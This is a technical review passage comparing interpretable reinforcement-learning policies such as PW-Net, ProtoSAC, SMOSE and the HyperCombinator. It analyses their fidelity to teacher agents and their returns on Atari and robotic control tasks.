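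Ragodos and colleagues trained the prototypes, the weights and this layer by behaviour cloning on 30,000 state-action pairs per game. The loss combines the usual penalty for disagreeing with the teacher, the penalty on $A$, and three terms that shape the prototypes. One term draws each state towards some prototype of its own action, another keeps it away from prototypes of other actions, and the last keeps each prototype near a real state. They projected the prototypes every 25 passes through the data. Many prototypes landed on the same frame, so they merged the duplicates and combined their weights. In the first level of Super Mario Bros., this cut 350 prototypes to 17.

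To see how much fidelity is lost by using prototypes, the researchers also trained ResNet-18, a standard image network that provides no explanations, to copy the same agents. They measured fidelity on 10,000 fresh states per game, and again on states where the agent had just switched actions.

| Game | ProtoX, all states | ResNet clone, all states | ProtoX, action changes | ResNet clone, action changes | Prototypes in ProtoX |
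|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 95% | 95% | 84% | 80% | 33 |
| Seaquest | 96% | 98% | 87% | 99% | 42 |
| Mario, level 1-1 | 93% | 99% | 94% | 97% | 17 |
| Mario, level 8-3 | 95% | 99% | 89% | 99% | 12 |

Over all states, ProtoX trails the clone by 3 points on average. Part of that gap may come from the different encoders, and each figure rests on a single training run, so a difference of a point or two could be chance. (Trees copied with VIPER managed only 45 per cent in Pong and 31 per cent in Seaquest.)

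Frames where the action changes are a harder test, because game-playing agents often hold one action for many frames and a copy can score well by getting these long stretches right. If an agent changed its action in one frame out of ten, a policy that repeated the agent's previous action would have 90 per cent fidelity but would never begin a jump. ProtoX's fidelity at the changes is lower than its overall figure by 11 points in Pong, 9 in Seaquest and 6 in Mario 8-3, though it is a point higher in Mario 1-1. The clone's lead over ProtoX grows from 2 points to 12 in Seaquest and from 4 to 10 in Mario 8-3. Overall fidelity therefore understates how often the prototype policy misses a change that an ordinary network reproduces.

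The main tables give no returns, which is consistent with ProtoX's purpose as a surrogate. The quadratic bound can't replace measured returns, because at an error rate of 5 per cent it is uninformative for episodes longer than 20 steps, and a Mario level lasts much longer.

### Keeping the teacher's encoder

*Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes* (Kenny, Tucker and Shah, 2023) introduces the Prototype-Wrapper Network (PW-Net), a policy intended to act in the agent's place. It keeps the agent's encoder $f$ and replaces the agent's last linear layer with a prototype layer. People choose the prototypes and set the weights by hand. For Car Racing, the concepts are "right turn", "left turn", "accelerate" and "brake", according to a copy of the project's readme on Ecosyste.ms.

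The encoder, prototypes and weights are all fixed, so training changes only a small adapter layer $h_j$ for each prototype. The policy measures the distance between the transformed features $h_j(z)$ and the prototype $p_j$. Each adapter can pick out the features that matter for its own prototype, such as the curve of the road for "left turn".

Choosing prototypes by hand takes time and some knowledge of the task. In *Understanding Deep RL agent decisions*, Borzillo, Ragno and Capobianco (2023) present Shared-PW-Net, which learns them during training. It has one adapter, a common pool of prototypes and a few slots for each action. At first every slot holds a blend of the whole pool. Over 30 passes through the data, the blend sharpens until each slot holds one prototype, while a penalty discourages two slots of the same action from holding the same prototype. Different actions may share a prototype.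 In their example Car Racing policy, two prototypes of right-hand bends count towards both steering and braking. The output weights are also trainable. The prototypes start as the centres of clusters of states in which the teacher used a given action strongly, and they are projected every second pass from the tenth pass onwards.

In their principal prototype analysis, Vamshi and Yang find the prototypes before training the wrapper. They run the teacher, record its encoded states and actions, and sort the states into classes by action. For continuous controls, they use the control with the largest absolute value, so hard pushes forwards and backwards at the same joint fall into one class. In Car Racing, however, they treat left and right as separate controls. They then train a small network to gather the states of each class around a movable centre while keeping distances consistent with the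 local shape of the data. They estimate that shape by collecting neighbours around a point for as long as a flat three-dimensional patch can reconstruct them all well enough. After this training, the recorded state nearest to each centre becomes that class's prototype. Finally, they train a PW-Net around these fixed prototypes for ten passes.

ProtoX works with discrete actions, such as button presses. *This State Looks Like That* describes copying methods as typically restricted to such tasks, but PW-Net and its descendants have run on Car Racing, Bipedal Walker and Humanoid Standup, which all have continuous controls.

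### Which loss trained the wrappers

The two later studies describe differently how wrappers learn. Vamshi and Yang write that their PW-Net trains "exclusively on the RL objective" (RL is reinforcement learning). They also write that a variant, PW-Net*, learns its prototypes during training while also optimising for "RL performance". Taken literally, these descriptions would mean that both are trained on task reward.

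Other details in their paper also suggest copying. The data pair encoded states with the teacher's actions and contain no rewards, and training consists of ten passes through this fixed file. They also describe their whole method as working on a fixed, already trained policy.

Borzillo and colleagues state that Kenny and colleagues trained PW-Net by distillation, and they trained their own network the same way. This matches the readme on Ecosyste.ms, in which the user first runs a script that collects data and then trains PW-Net, PW-Net* and a third baseline. So "RL objective" almost certainly means agreement with the teacher's actions. The returns in both studies come from test episodes run after training, and all the wrappers can be treated as copies.

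### Returns on six tasks

Vamshi and Yang tested their wrapper on six tasks, including Bipedal Walker, Acrobot and Humanoid Standup. In Bipedal Walker, a two-legged robot must cross uneven ground. In Acrobot, a two-part pendulum must swing up to a given height. In Humanoid Standup, a simulated person with 17 controls must get up from the floor. The k-means baseline uses the centres of state clusters as its prototypes.

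| Return | Black box | Principal prototype analysis | PW-Net | PW-Net* | k-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Racing | 219.6 ± 0.9 | 220.9 ± 0.9 | 220.7 ± 0.3 | −10.2 ± 2.2 | −1.6 ± 0.8 |
| Pong | 12.07 ± 0.39 | 14.96 ± 0.45 | 10.72 ± 0.26 | 8.64 ± 1.27 | −19.47 ± 2.49 |
| Bipedal Walker | 312.3 ± 0.2 | 312.1 ± 0.2 | 308.3 ± 3.4 | 197.9 ± 52.2 | −105.7 ± 0.5 |
| Lunar Lander | 214.8 ± 1.1 | 218.0 ± 1.5 | 216.4 ± 1.7 | 131.0 ± 89.5 | −423.4 ± 97.9 |
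| Acrobot | −85.5 ± 3.4 | −83.1 ± 2.4 | −84.7 ± 2.4 | not given | not given |
| Humanoid Standup | 74,931 ± 838 | 75,113 ± 840 | 74,980 ± 817 | not given | not given |

Vamshi and Yang call the figures after the ± sign standard deviations in one place and standard errors in another. Under either interpretation, principal prototype analysis is not clearly worse than its teacher on any of the six tasks, and it is clearly better in Pong.

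PW-Net also matches its teacher on five tasks. In Pong it is 1.35 points behind, on a scale from −21 to 21. This small gap may not be real. Vamshi and Yang remeasured the black box but took PW-Net's Pong and Car Racing scores from the original work, because PW-Net's hand-picked prototypes were hard to reproduce. Borzillo and colleagues give the same Pong score for PW-Net, 10.72 ± 0.26, so the two tables probably report a single measurement. Kenny and colleagues state in their abstract that PW-Net does not perform worse than black-box models.

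Vamshi and Yang left out PW-Net*, k-means and VIPER on Acrobot and Humanoid Standup, saying that these methods fail to scale to such high-dimensional tasks. That reason is strange for Acrobot, whose state has only six numbers, so the missing results are weak evidence that the methods fail on it.

These wrappers have also matched some fairly ordinary agents, and the results would mean more if the teachers had been strong. The Car Racing agent earns about 219, whereas the Farama Foundation's example of a completed lap earns 926.8. Either this agent drives far from perfectly or the studies scored the task differently. In Pong, the black box scores 12, below the 14 points at which Kohler and colleagues count the game as solved.

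### What the inherited encoder contributes

The obvious reason wrappers perform about as well as their teachers is that they reuse the teacher's encoder. The teacher's last layer is linear, so the encoder already turns pixels or joint angles into features from which a weighted sum gives a good action. A student that starts from these features has much less to learn than one that starts from the raw state.

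The adapters make copying the teacher even easier. The teacher's score for an action is a weighted sum of features, and an adapter can learn the same sum. If it does so and discards everything else about the state and the prototype, the distance between them is the difference between the teacher's scores for that action in the two states. If the prototype is a state where the teacher scored the action about as highly as it ever does, similarity rises with the teacher's score, and the wrapper will mostly choose the same action as the teacher.

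Training may not find this solution, but its existence means that the policy class nearly contains the teacher. The theory of Foster and colleagues predicts that behaviour cloning works well in this case. The errors that accumulate when a small tree imitates a large network are unlikely here. However, the explanation may reveal little about why the policy chose an action. A picture of a left-hand bend would appear next to the action, although the teacher's old score had in effect decided it.

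One result from Vamshi and Yang fits this suspicion. Nobody had picked prototypes for Acrobot and Humanoid Standup, so for PW-Net they used the average of all the encoded states in each action class. An average need not correspond to any state the agent could be in, yet on both tasks PW-Net matched the return of the black box and of the version with carefully selected prototypes. The choice of prototypes hardly affected the return on at least those two tasks, though it may still matter a great deal to a person who has to make sense of them.

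However, the encoder alone isn't enough, since PW-Net* and the k-means baseline had the same encoder and did badly. The k-means failure is hard to interpret. Vamshi and Yang state that their methods differ only in how they select prototypes, but with one cluster per action, the cluster's centre is the class average, and class averages worked well for PW-Net elsewhere. The baseline may therefore have lacked something else, such as trained adapters.

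A cleaner test would train the same wrapper twice, once with the teacher's encoder and once with a new one. ProtoX comes closest to the second case. In Pong, it reached 95 per cent fidelity with its own encoder, while Borzillo and colleagues report 88 to 89 per cent for the two best wrappers that used the teacher's. This shows that high fidelity is possible without the teacher's encoder, but not that a new encoder is better, because the teachers were different. ProtoX's main results don't include returns, so it remains unclear whether a high return is also possible.

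The inherited encoder also makes it harder to separate the effects of copying from those of training on reward. The teachers in these experiments learned by standard reinforcement learning, so the reward shaped the encoders that the wrappers reuse, and only the small part after the encoder learned by copying. A PW-Net that matches its teacher is therefore weak evidence that copying can produce a good policy from scratch. It provides very little evidence about small trees or formulas, which can't reuse a teacher's encoder and remain readable.

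### Learning the prototypes at the same time

PW-Net* performs much worse than the other wrappers. In Vamshi and Yang's table, it scores 198 on Bipedal Walker, against the black box's 312. On Lunar Lander it averages 131, below the 200 needed to solve the task. The large ± values suggest that some runs went much better than others, which is typical of unstable training.

Its score in Car Racing differs between research groups. Borzillo and colleagues tested the same pre-trained agent and several wrappers, running 30 episodes for each of 15 random seeds. They also built PW-Net**, which has the same structure as PW-Net* but projects its prototypes regularly during training instead of once at the end.

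| | Car Racing return | Mean squared difference from the teacher's controls | Pong return | Pong fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 218.41 ± 3.00 | – | 11.94 ± 0.16 | – |
| PW-Net | 218.57 ± 0.08 | 0.06 | 10.72 ± 0.26 | 88.9% |
| Shared-PW-Net | 219.35 ± 0.41 | 0.44 | 13.03 ± 0.74 | 88.1% |
| PW-Net* | 112.05 ± 0.30 | 343.80 | 8.85 ± 1.69 | 84.8% |
| PW-Net** | 111.97 ± 0.35 | 2.88 | 9.97 ± 0.84 | 81.7% |

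PW-Net* earns 112 in Car Racing in Borzillo and colleagues' study and −10 in Vamshi and Yang's. The teachers' scores differ by about one point, and the spread within each study is at most about two, so chance can't explain the 122-point gap. The implementations may have differed. Borzillo and colleagues describe a network with a single adapter, trainable prototypes and weights, and projection at the end. Vamshi and Yang describe extra loss terms that pull states towards prototypes of their own class and away from the others. PW-Net* loses a lot of reward in both studies, but the amount evidently depends on implementation details, so neither figure can be taken as the reward lost by learning prototypes jointly.

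Like PW-Net* and PW-Net**, Shared-PW-Net uses one adapter and learns its prototypes and weights while copying the same teacher, and it earns 219. A policy with a very similar form can therefore reach the teacher's return, so the form is unlikely to have held the other two at 112. Most of their loss in return comes from how they were trained, but not from copying itself, because Shared-PW-Net also learned by copying.

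The optimisation must have gone wrong. Late projection may be one cause, since it moves the prototypes when the weights can no longer adapt. Regular projection brought the controls of PW-Net** much closer to the teacher's, but its return stayed at 112. Borzillo and colleagues credit the success of Shared-PW-Net to its slots and to how its prototypes are initialised. Their further tests suggest that initialisation matters less than the rest. With random initialisation, Shared-PW-Net still earned between 211 and 219 in Car Racing, depending on the number of prototypes and slots. Initialisation therefore added at most 8 points, while the gap to PW-Net** is 107. That leaves the slots, or some other difference between the networks, to explain most of the gap.

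Vamshi and Yang blame joint training, in which the search for good prototypes competes with the search for good actions. Their own method separates the two searches and does well, which fits their explanation. But Shared-PW-Net learns prototypes and actions together and also does well, at least on the two tasks where anyone has tried it, so joint training seems to be risky but not certain to fail.

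### Fidelity and return come apart

In the same experiments, the copy that agreed most with its teacher was often not the one that scored highest. In Pong, PW-Net has the highest fidelity of the four wrappers (88.9 per cent) and scores 10.72. Shared-PW-Net agrees with the teacher slightly less often but scores 13.03, more than the teacher. PW-Net** has the lowest fidelity but scores higher than PW-Net*, though by less than the spread between runs.

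Car Racing is a more extreme case. PW-Net* and PW-Net** have the same return, but PW-Net*'s mean squared difference from the teacher's controls is about 120 times larger. Its value of 344 implies typical errors of around 18, while steering ranges only from −1 to 1, so the network must be producing values far outside the usable range. If the simulator clips such values to the limit, as many do, an error of 18 would affect the car about as much as an error of 2.

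Disagreement with the agent can be harmless in Pong for a similar reason. The agent has six actions, but the paddle can only move up, move down or stay still, so several actions produce the same movement. A student that picks a different action with the same effect has lower fidelity but earns the same return. Even a different movement may not affect the return while the ball is at the other end of the screen.

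Harmless disagreements explain why a copy can match its teacher's score at 88 per cent fidelity, but not why it scores higher. Part of Shared-PW-Net's advantage comes from selection, since its score of 13.03 in Pong is the best of eight versions that Borzillo and colleagues tried, with different numbers of prototypes and slots and different starting points. The eight average about 12.5, half a point above the teacher, and one scored slightly below it. Their fidelity ranged only from 86.8 to 88.8 per cent, and the most faithful version scored 12.27.

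The gain in Vamshi and Yang's table, from 12.07 to 14.96, is harder to dismiss. They suggest that prototypes act as a regulariser, because a wrapper that has to base its choices on a few typical states may drop some of the teacher's erratic decisions. This is plausible for a teacher that plays Pong at a middling level and has mistakes to remove. They also found that as the number of prototypes increases, the return in Pong rises and then falls, while in Bipedal Walker it rises and then levels off. They attribute the decline to noise in features derived from pixels. If so, using fewer prototypes can improve return as well as readability, at least in some tasks.

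### The missing comparison

None of the tables includes the same prototype network trained on reward, which limits what can be concluded from them about copying. On Bipedal Walker, principal prototype analysis scores 0.2 below its teacher, so restricting the policy to prototype form lowers the score by at most 0.2 relative to the teacher. In Pong, a prototype policy beats the teacher by 2.9 points, so the restriction does not keep the policy from matching the teacher. On these tasks, the restriction reduces reward by essentially nothing when the prototype policy can include a large opaque encoder.

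We don't know how much return is lost by training a policy to copy, because the best return in the class is unknown. A wrapper that earns 219 in Car Racing could have lost nothing by copying, or it could have lost several hundred points that its teacher never earned either. In Pong there is direct evidence of such a loss. Principal prototype analysis reached 14.96, so if the class includes every choice of prototypes, PW-Net's 10.72 is at least 4.2 points below the best return in the class. But both policies were trained to copy, so we can't tell from this difference whether training on reward would have done better than both.

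A fair test would also require deciding whether to reuse the teacher's encoder. One experiment would keep that encoder frozen and train only the adapters on reward, which would isolate the effect of the loss function. Another would train the whole prototype network on reward from the start, without a teacher. The second is closer to the choice an engineer faces in practice, but a difference in return could then come from either the encoder or the prototype layer.

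Borzillo and colleagues list their method's reliance on an existing agent as a limitation. They propose dropping behaviour cloning so that the network can learn directly from the task and avoid inheriting the agent's biases. Vamshi and Yang suggest using their prototype search while the policy is still being trained, so that the encoder learns features that suit both the task and the explanation.

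## Experiments with prototype policies trained on reward

A prototype policy can also learn a task from its reward, without copying a teacher. Several such policies, and some similar ones, earn about as much reward as neural networks trained on the same tasks. The gap depends on how many prototypes the policy has, how it measures similarity, and which network it is compared with. On the running task HalfCheetah, one readable policy earns 1 per cent more reward than one neural network and 38 per cent less than another, although all three learned with the same algorithm.

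### A readable actor and an opaque critic

Most of these policies learn by an actor-critic method, which trains the policy, called the actor, together with a critic. The critic, usually a neural network, estimates how much return will follow if the agent takes a given action in a given state, and is discarded after training. Akrour and colleagues simplified the policy but not the critic because the policy is usually the simpler function, and so easier to approximate.

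ProtoSAC, which *This State Looks Like That* introduced at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, follows this pattern. It puts a prototype actor inside Soft Actor-Critic (SAC). SAC stores the steps the agent has taken in a buffer and learns from samples of them, as *Differentiable Weightless Controllers* (2025) describes. Each stored step consists of a state $s$, an action $a$, the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$. For each sampled step, training moves the critic's estimate $Q(s,a)$ towards

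$$r+\gamma\left[Q(s',a')-\alpha\log\pi(a'\mid s')\right],$$

where $a'$ is an action drawn from the current policy $\pi$ and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The term with $\alpha$ is a bonus for unpredictable behaviour, which keeps the agent exploring. The actor's parameters then change so as to raise

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[Q(s,a)-\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)\right].$$

In practice, SAC trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates, because a single critic's estimates tend to be too high. The actor outputs a mean and a spread for each control, and a squashing function keeps the result within the allowed range, as in the version described in *Reinforcement Learning with Prototypical Representations* (2021). The agent samples its actions from this distribution during training and always takes the mean action once deployed.

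Unlike a teacher's estimates, the critic's estimates reflect what follows when the student itself keeps acting, which matters for simple policies. In the ledge example, the teacher's estimates favoured the ledge. If the student slips once in ten steps, the estimates of a critic trained alongside it would settle near 5.86 for the ledge and 8 for the road, so the actor would learn to take the road. But the critic starts with uninformed estimates and can learn only from what the student happens to try.

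ProtoSAC's actor is a set of learned prototypes. Each prototype represents a cluster of states and has a Gaussian distribution over actions, with a typical action and a spread around it. The policy mixes these distributions in proportion to how similar the current state is to each prototype. Suppose a lander's state has a weight of 0.7 on an upright prototype, whose typical sideways thrust is 0, and 0.3 on a tilted prototype, whose typical thrust is 0.8. The average thrust is then 0.24, and a person can see that all of it comes from the tilted prototype.

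*This State Looks Like That* reports matching SAC on eight continuous-control tasks, from balancing a pendulum to landing a lunar module. Other readable actors have done about as well when paired with a neural critic. In *Neural+Symbolic Approaches for Interpretable Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, Yang et al. (2026) use a set of rules as the actor and report that it matches or exceeds representative reinforcement-learning methods in seven environments.

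### Prototypes taken from the agent's own experience

An older experiment shows in more detail what such a policy gives up. Akrour and colleagues first posted their mixture of interpretable experts in June 2020 and revised it in November 2021. They had in mind the printed solutions for a Rubik's cube, in which a stuck player finds the picture that looks like the cube in hand and makes the move shown beside it. Their policy is a list of such pairs, each with a prototype state $s_i$ and an action $m_i$. It computes the average action $\mu(s)$ in four steps:

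$$\varphi_i=e^{-\tau\lVert s-s_i\rVert^2},\qquad w_i=c_i\,\varphi_i,\qquad \psi_i=\frac{w_i}{1+\sum_j w_j},\qquad \mu(s)=\sum_i\psi_i\,m_i .$$

The similarity $\varphi_i$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the state moves away from the prototype, at a rate set by the constant $\tau$. Each prototype has a learned weight $c_i$, and $\psi_i$ is that prototype's share of the action.

Suppose a hopping robot has one prototype with its foot on the ground and a torque of 0.9, and another in the air with a torque of −0.4, both with weight 20. If the similarities are 0.5 and 0.05, then $w$ is 10 and 1, the shares are 10/12 and 1/12, and the torque is about 0.72. The remaining 1/12 comes from the 1 in the denominator and belongs to a default action of zero. If both similarities drop to 0.001, the prototypes' combined share is only 4 per cent and the robot applies almost no torque. A person can tell from such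 a low total that the state resembles none of the prototypes.

Unlike PW-Net, the policy measures distance directly on the raw state, without an encoder. This makes it readable from input to output, but only for states where distance is a meaningful measure of similarity, such as joint angles and speeds. Akrour and colleagues left image inputs for future work.

Because gradient descent can't pick prototypes from a list of visited states, training alternates between two kinds of update. After each batch of experience, a neural network estimates the advantage of each action taken, meaning how much better it was than the policy's average action in that state. In one round, gradient steps use these advantages to improve the policy's actions, weights and exploration noise. In the next, a random search tries replacing prototypes with recently visited states, and then gradient steps adjust the actions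 and noise again.

The search doesn't use the reward. It prefers sets of prototypes in which each visited state is close to one prototype and far from the others, and scores a set by averaging

$$\varphi_{(1)}(s)-\tfrac{1}{3}\left[\varphi_{(1)}(s)+\varphi_{(2)}(s)+\varphi_{(3)}(s)\right]$$

over visited states, where $\varphi_{(1)}$ is the highest similarity, $\varphi_{(2)}$ the next highest, and so on. Similarities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 score 0.53, whereas 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8 score only 0.07, because three prototypes are doing one prototype's job. Akrour and colleagues also tried choosing prototypes by advantage, but spreading them out worked better. So the reward sets what the policy does near each example, and it helps to pick the initial examples, but it has only an indirect influence on which ones the policy ends up with.

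Two limits keep the process stable. The first caps how much each update can change the policy's action probabilities on average, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and the search discards any swap that would exceed this cap. The second sets a minimum level of exploration noise. The policy starts with a single active prototype and can do very little at first, so without this minimum it might stop exploring before it had found useful examples.

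### Ten prototypes or forty

Akrour and colleagues ran their method 25 times on each of seven tasks. They tried 10, 20 and 40 prototypes on four PyBullet walking tasks: Hopper (one leg), Walker2D (two legs), HalfCheetah and Ant (four legs). On the other three, Bipedal Walker and two pendulum tasks, they tried 5, 10 and 20. For comparison, they trained a neural network with two layers of 64 units using each of two standard algorithms, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO).

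With the largest number of prototypes, Akrour and colleagues' policies earned more reward than networks trained with PPO on five of the seven tasks, and more than networks trained with TRPO on two. On at least three tasks, therefore, the prototype policy earned more than one network and less than another with the same architecture. With few enough prototypes to inspect comfortably, it earned less than both networks on all seven tasks. Their abstract describes the policies as matching neural networks, which is fair for the larger ones, but they accept a small loss in performance for the readable ones.

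Ten prototypes were enough for a walking gait on Ant, and forty beat both networks by a wide margin. Each prototype takes 37 numbers (28 for the state, 8 for the action and 1 for the weight). Including the exploration noise, the policy with ten prototypes has 378 numbers and the one with forty has 1,488, compared with 6,544 for the network. A linear policy with 232 numbers did far worse, so small size alone doesn't explain the success. An earlier, similar method stored more than 3,000 examples for a double pendulum, whose state has only four numbers.

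Other tasks needed more prototypes. Hopper took 20 to compete with the networks, and HalfCheetah took 40 to slightly outperform PPO and come close to TRPO. On Walker2D, the robot learned only to keep its balance, not to walk, even with 40 prototypes. Akrour and colleagues doubt that the size of the state is the reason, since Ant's state is larger and HalfCheetah's is only slightly smaller. The risk of falling doesn't explain it either, because Hopper can fall too. It seems hard to predict from a task's description how many prototypes it will need.

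The small policies' performance gap shrinks as the number of prototypes grows, so the form of the policy may explain some of it, but part of it probably comes from training. In the ten-prototype policies that Akrour and colleagues examined, Hopper's movement relied mainly on three prototypes and HalfCheetah's on four. Yet when they trained policies with so few prototypes from the start, the robots could at most stay upright. If those three or four prototypes could keep the robot moving by themselves, then policies that small can produce a working gait, but training at that size didn't find it. This suggests training with spare prototypes and pruning them afterwards, as Akrour and colleagues did by hand before inspecting the policies.

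### Letting gradient descent move the prototypes

Requiring every prototype to be a real state made training much more complicated, so Akrour and colleagues tested whether the requirement was worth it. They kept the same policy form but let PPO or TRPO move the prototypes freely by gradient descent, with 24 runs on each of the four walking tasks.

At first, none of the runs produced a successful gait. On HalfCheetah, the freely adjusted policy trained with PPO still had a higher average return than the original method, so the robot was collecting reward without running properly. Return is the performance measure here, but it is only as good as the reward function. Akrour and colleagues then added their lower limit on exploration noise to both algorithms, which gave the policies time to find suitable prototypes before settling on a way to move. With this change, on every task at least one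 of the two algorithms beat the original method. Both beat it on only one task, so the choice of algorithm mattered about as much as the freedom to move the prototypes.

The freely moved prototypes, however, had drifted into impossible positions, some with the robot's limbs passing through each other or its body at an unnatural angle. To see what each prototype did, Akrour and colleagues placed the robot in the prototype's state and applied its action for five time steps. When the prototypes were taken from experience, the resulting clips clearly explained Hopper's gait: one prototype pushed off, another turned the ankle to level the foot, and a third handled the landing. The clips from the freely moved prototypes had no visible relation to how the robot actually moved.

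Blending may explain this. If two prototypes have torques of 5 and −5 and shares of 0.55 and 0.45, the result is a torque of 0.5, which resembles neither. When the prototypes lie outside the range of real states, the policy can blend like this all the time. It would still have ten prototypes and the same formula, so judged by its parameter count it would seem as readable as before.

Free prototypes therefore increase the return but make the policy less explainable. Any policy with real-state prototypes could also be built with free prototypes, so the best return with free prototypes can't be lower. But Akrour and colleagues point out that free prototypes are also easier to train, and their experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

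### Eight linear controllers in place of prototypes

In 2025, Vincze, Ferrarotti and colleagues (2025), in *SMOSE*, presented a policy that sorts states into groups, as a prototype policy does, but responds differently within each group. A prototype contributes one fixed action. SMOSE has eight small controllers, each of which computes the action as a weighted sum of the numbers in the state. A router, also linear, gives every controller a score, and only the controller with the highest score acts:

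$$m^*=\arg\max_m\;\Theta_m\cdot s,\qquad a=\theta_{m^*}\cdot s .$$

Here $\Theta_m$ holds the router's weights for controller $m$, and $\theta_m$ holds that controller's own weights. Each action comes from a single controller, so a reader who wants to understand an action needs to look only at that controller.

The link to prototypes is closer than it seems. When a policy looks for the prototype nearest to a state, the term $\lVert s\rVert^2$ is the same for every candidate and drops out:

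$$\arg\min_j\lVert s-p_j\rVert^2=\arg\max_j\left(2\,p_j\cdot s-\lVert p_j\rVert^2\right).$$

The nearest prototype is thus the one with the highest linear score. If each weighted sum in SMOSE can include a constant, as the published parameter counts imply, then a policy that takes the fixed action of the nearest of eight prototypes is a special case of SMOSE, and the best such policy can't get more reward than the best SMOSE policy. However, SMOSE doesn't store examples that a person could look at.

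Vincze and colleagues train the router and the controllers together with SAC and a neural critic. They add two penalties to discourage the router from sending most states to a few controllers, which would leave the others untrained. They chose eight controllers as a compromise between return and readability. After training, they also fit small decision trees to the router's choices to help show when each controller takes over. These trees copy the router but don't choose actions, so they can be wrong about it, as any surrogate can.

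For Reacher, a two-jointed arm that must touch a target, Vincze and colleagues explain all eight controllers after setting aside the small weights. Only four quantities matter much: the target's two coordinates and the fingertip's distance from it in each direction. Some controllers are puzzling because they push the arm away from the target. Vincze and colleagues suggest that one of these builds up the arm's momentum for later steps. That may well be right, but it is an interpretation, because the weights show only what the controller does in a given state.

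### Which network to compare with

Vincze and colleagues compared SMOSE with three neural networks trained with the same algorithm. One has about as many parameters as SMOSE uses for a single decision (the router plus one controller). Another has about as many as SMOSE has in total. The third is the standard SAC network, which has about 70,000 parameters or more. They trained each policy ten times, for a million steps each time, and tested each trained policy on 100 episodes. The PPO figures come from a published benchmark.

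| Return | SMOSE | Network of equal active size | Network of equal total size | Standard SAC network | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 4,224 ± 26 | 2,967 ± 77 | 4,021 ± 193 | 4,358 ± 583 | 3,362 ± 793 |
| Hopper | 2,816 ± 446 | 3,076 ± 178 | 3,224 ± 178 | 2,636 ± 424 | 2,312 ± 655 |
| Ant | 3,245 ± 381 | 4,163 ± 298 | 4,894 ± 600 | 5,255 ± 1,071 | 2,327 ± 872 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,310 ± 132 | 7,214 ± 87 | 8,992 ± 81 | 11,810 ± 256 | 2,308 ± 1,527 |
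| Reacher | −5.5 ± 2.3 | −4.8 ± 1.8 | −4.0 ± 1.6 | −3.8 ± 1.5 | −6.6 ± 2.4 |
| Swimmer | 45 ± 2 | 59 ± 3 | 72 ± 2 | 69 ± 3 | 93 ± 20 |

On HalfCheetah, SMOSE's relative performance depends heavily on which network it is compared with. SMOSE uses 360 of its 1,872 parameters for each decision. It earns 96 points more than the network of equal active size, 1,682 fewer than the network of equal total size, and 4,500 fewer than the standard network. It earns three times as much as PPO.

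On HalfCheetah, SMOSE scores 4,500 points lower than the standard network. The smaller network with 1,842 parameters, which is just as opaque as the standard one, already scores 2,818 points lower. So more than 60 per cent of the performance apparently lost to interpretability is due to having few parameters, and the rest is due to replacing a small network with switched linear controllers.

Both comparisons are valid, but they suit different purposes. An engineer who would otherwise deploy the standard network loses 4,500 points by choosing SMOSE, and the full loss matters even though a small network would also have lost some of those points. A researcher who wants to know how much reward is lost by using linear controllers instead of hidden layers should hold the size fixed. Size can mean the active parameters, which matter for reading one decision, or all the parameters, which matter for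 reading the whole policy. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023) trains trees with SAC and likewise compares them with networks of several sizes.

The standard network isn't always the strongest baseline either. On Hopper, it earns less than both small networks and 180 points less than SMOSE, although SMOSE and the standard network each have a spread above 400. On Walker2d, SMOSE clearly beats the network of equal active size. It scores 134 points less than the standard network, but that network's spread is 583, so the readable form doesn't measurably reduce reward there.

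The comparison with other interpretable policies is less reliable and can't show that linear controllers are better than prototypes. Vincze and colleagues report much lower returns for Akrour and colleagues' forty-prototype policy than for SMOSE on four tasks. But they estimated the prototype policy's returns from published graphs of the PyBullet versions, while SMOSE ran in MuJoCo. Akrour and colleagues note that the PyBullet tasks are generally harder because the robots are heavier. The listed figures for Ant and HalfCheetah are also identical, including the spread (2,210.5 ± 175.5), so one of them is probably a mistake.

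### Ant and Swimmer

SMOSE does badly on two tasks, probably for different reasons. On Ant, it trails the three SAC networks by 918, 1,649 and 2,010 points. Its early progress resembled that of the network of equal active size, but three of the ten training runs finished below average and pulled the result down, while most of the others did better. All ten used the same policy class, so the stronger runs show that the class can do better than the average in the table. Training therefore accounts for some of the gap on Ant, and the policy's form lowers the score by at most 2,010 points relative to the standard network.

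On Swimmer, SMOSE scores 45 points, about a third less than the standard network's 69. But every policy trained with SAC did poorly there. PPO scored 93. Two methods that evolve small programs by trial and selection scored about 280, a figure Vincze and colleagues again estimated from graphs. If those estimates are roughly right, readable programs scored about four times as high as the standard SAC network. Because that network is itself so far from a good solution, the 24-point gap between it and SMOSE is very little evidence of how much reward a policy loses by being readable.

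ProtoSAC's results need the same careful interpretation, since its baseline is also SAC. Matching SAC would be a considerable achievement on HalfCheetah but not on Swimmer.

### Raw states and hidden choices

SMOSE and Akrour and colleagues' policy both work directly on the state and lose some return when they are small. Policies that put a neural network between the state and the explanation tend to lose less, as PW-Net did with its teacher's encoder.

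In *Piecewise Linear Parametrization of Policies for Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Wabartha and Pineau propose a partly interpretable policy called the HyperCombinator. Like SMOSE, it picks one linear controller at each step and learns from reward through SAC, but it uses a neural network to pick the controller. A person can read exactly how the chosen controller computes an action but not why the network chose it, which Wabartha and Pineau name as a limitation.

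With eight controllers, the HyperCombinator scored no more than 3 per cent below ordinary SAC in 57 per cent of the control tasks tested. With 64 controllers, the figure rose to 78 per cent. Adding controllers had a similar effect to adding prototypes in the older experiment, and it has a similar drawback, since nobody can hold 64 sets of weights in mind. The tasks came from a different collection, the DeepMind Control Suite, so the results don't show how much the neural selector adds compared with SMOSE's linear router.

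The gap was wider on harder tasks. Wabartha and Pineau also trained a four-legged robot to reach goals in mazes, which requires finding a route as well as moving the legs. The policy with 64 controllers did well in all the mazes. The one with 16 usually solved a U-shaped and an S-shaped maze, and the one with 8 usually solved only the U-shaped one. All of them needed more experience than the neural network and failed more often, but every version reached the goal in at least one training run. Wabartha and Pineau observe that eight linear controllers are therefore enough to express a policy that reaches the goal. With fewer controllers, training did not reliably find such a policy.

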